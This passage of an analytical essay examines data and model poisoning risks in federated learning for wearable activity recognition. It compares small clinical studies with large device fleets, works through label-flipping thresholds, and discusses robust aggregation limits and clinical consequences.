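Scripted activities make targeted attacks look weaker. When all the volunteers perform the same six activities for similar lengths of time, attackers can't supply most of the data for any one activity, whereas in everyday use they could for falls. A script also makes honest clients more alike, so malicious updates stand out more and robust aggregation rules discard less of the useful information.

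Life at home is less orderly than a planned experiment. In *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (2026), four healthy young volunteers performed planned activities such as brushing their teeth and taking medication. The researchers then monitored an 84-year-old woman with dementia who lived alone and couldn't remember that she had removed a device. Periods when a device is off produce strange data without any malicious intent, and few wearable datasets include them.

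Accurate labels also make attacks look weaker, because honest mistakes reduce the number of false labels an attacker needs. Suppose attackers label all their sitting windows "standing". If everyone else's labels are correct, the attackers must supply half of all sitting windows to make the two labels equally common. If honest wearers also label 20% of their sitting windows "standing", the attackers need a share $s$ for which

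$$0.8\,(1-s) = 0.2\,(1-s) + s,$$

so $s$ is 37.5%. Honest errors also give attackers some cover. In one of the week-long home deployments, the researchers recorded 30 minutes of video for labelling, or about 0.3% of the week, which leaves little to check the other labels against.

Training and testing on the same people makes the clean model look too good, because it was trained on their movements. The effect on the measured damage is less clear. In Cao and colleagues' label-flipping test, for example, much of the harm may have been errors on the attackers' own windows. But a poisoned model might also do worse on new people than on those it was trained on. A better experiment would train on some people, both honest and malicious, and test only on others.

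### Thirty patients and a million watches

*Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (Aouedi, Sacco and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of federated system. The first has between two and 100 easily identified clients, usually organisations. The second has a large pool of less trusted personal devices that take part at random. A clinical study that gives watches to thirty patients has as few clients as the first kind, but its clients are personal devices, as in the second.

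| | Study of 30 patients | Fleet of a million |
|---|---|---|
| One client's share | 3.3% | 0.0001% |
| Attackers needed for 20% | 6 | 200,000 |
| Attackers needed for 0.1% | Less than one | 1,000 |
| Likeliest source of many attackers | Study staff, or a compromised study app | Fake accounts, malware or an insider |

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning did no harm to models shared by up to 100 organisations. They also think model poisoning is unlikely there, because organisations sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. These conclusions don't fully apply to the thirty patients. In the experiments with organisations, only a small share of the people supplying data were malicious. Their false data was diluted by honest people in the same organisation when they were spread evenly, and by the many honest organisations when they were concentrated in a few. Each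 patient's watch holds data from only one person, so one patient who gives wrong labels corrupts a whole client, and six corrupt a fifth of the clients.

Six patients are unlikely to conspire, and the study team knows who they are. The more serious risk is someone who manages all the watches, or a fault in the software the watches share. Either could corrupt half the clients or more, which is too many for Krum, the trimmed mean or the median to withstand. Restricting who can install software on the watches and logging changes would probably help more here than a better aggregation rule.

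Unlike the operators of a large fleet, the staff of a small study can also talk to the patients. If one watch sends odd updates, a nurse can find out whether the patient has a new limp or is wearing the watch on the wrong wrist. In a study of ill people, an unusual update is far more likely to reflect illness or a mistake than an attack, and automatically removing it could discard the data the study most needs.

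The harm from a wrong output depends on how people use it. A watch that miscounts steps does little harm, but wearables increasingly do more than count steps. GAO's *Wearable Technologies* (2026), a report to the US Congress, says that they could be used in clinical decisions. Samsung has announced a watch feature that detects a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber, a sign of heart failure. A missed warning could do serious harm, since Samsung says that only half of patients survive five years after a diagnosis of heart failure. The feature builds on an ECG algorithm that hospitals already use, though Samsung doesn't describe it as federated.

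A small loss of accuracy affects many people in a large fleet. If 1% of a million wearers have a serious fall each year, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 85% means 500 more missed falls a year. If the thirty patients have 20 falls between them, the same loss means one more missed fall. One false alarm a day for every 1,000 wearers would mean 1,000 needless alerts a day across the fleet, and emergency services might stop taking them seriously.

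A poisoned model used in a clinical study can harm people who never took part in the study. Suppose the study tests whether a drug prevents falls. If the model misses falls mainly among patients taking the drug, the drug will look more effective than it is, and doctors might then prescribe it to thousands of others. Comparing the model's output with patients' own reports and medical records would help catch this, and is much easier for thirty people than for a million.
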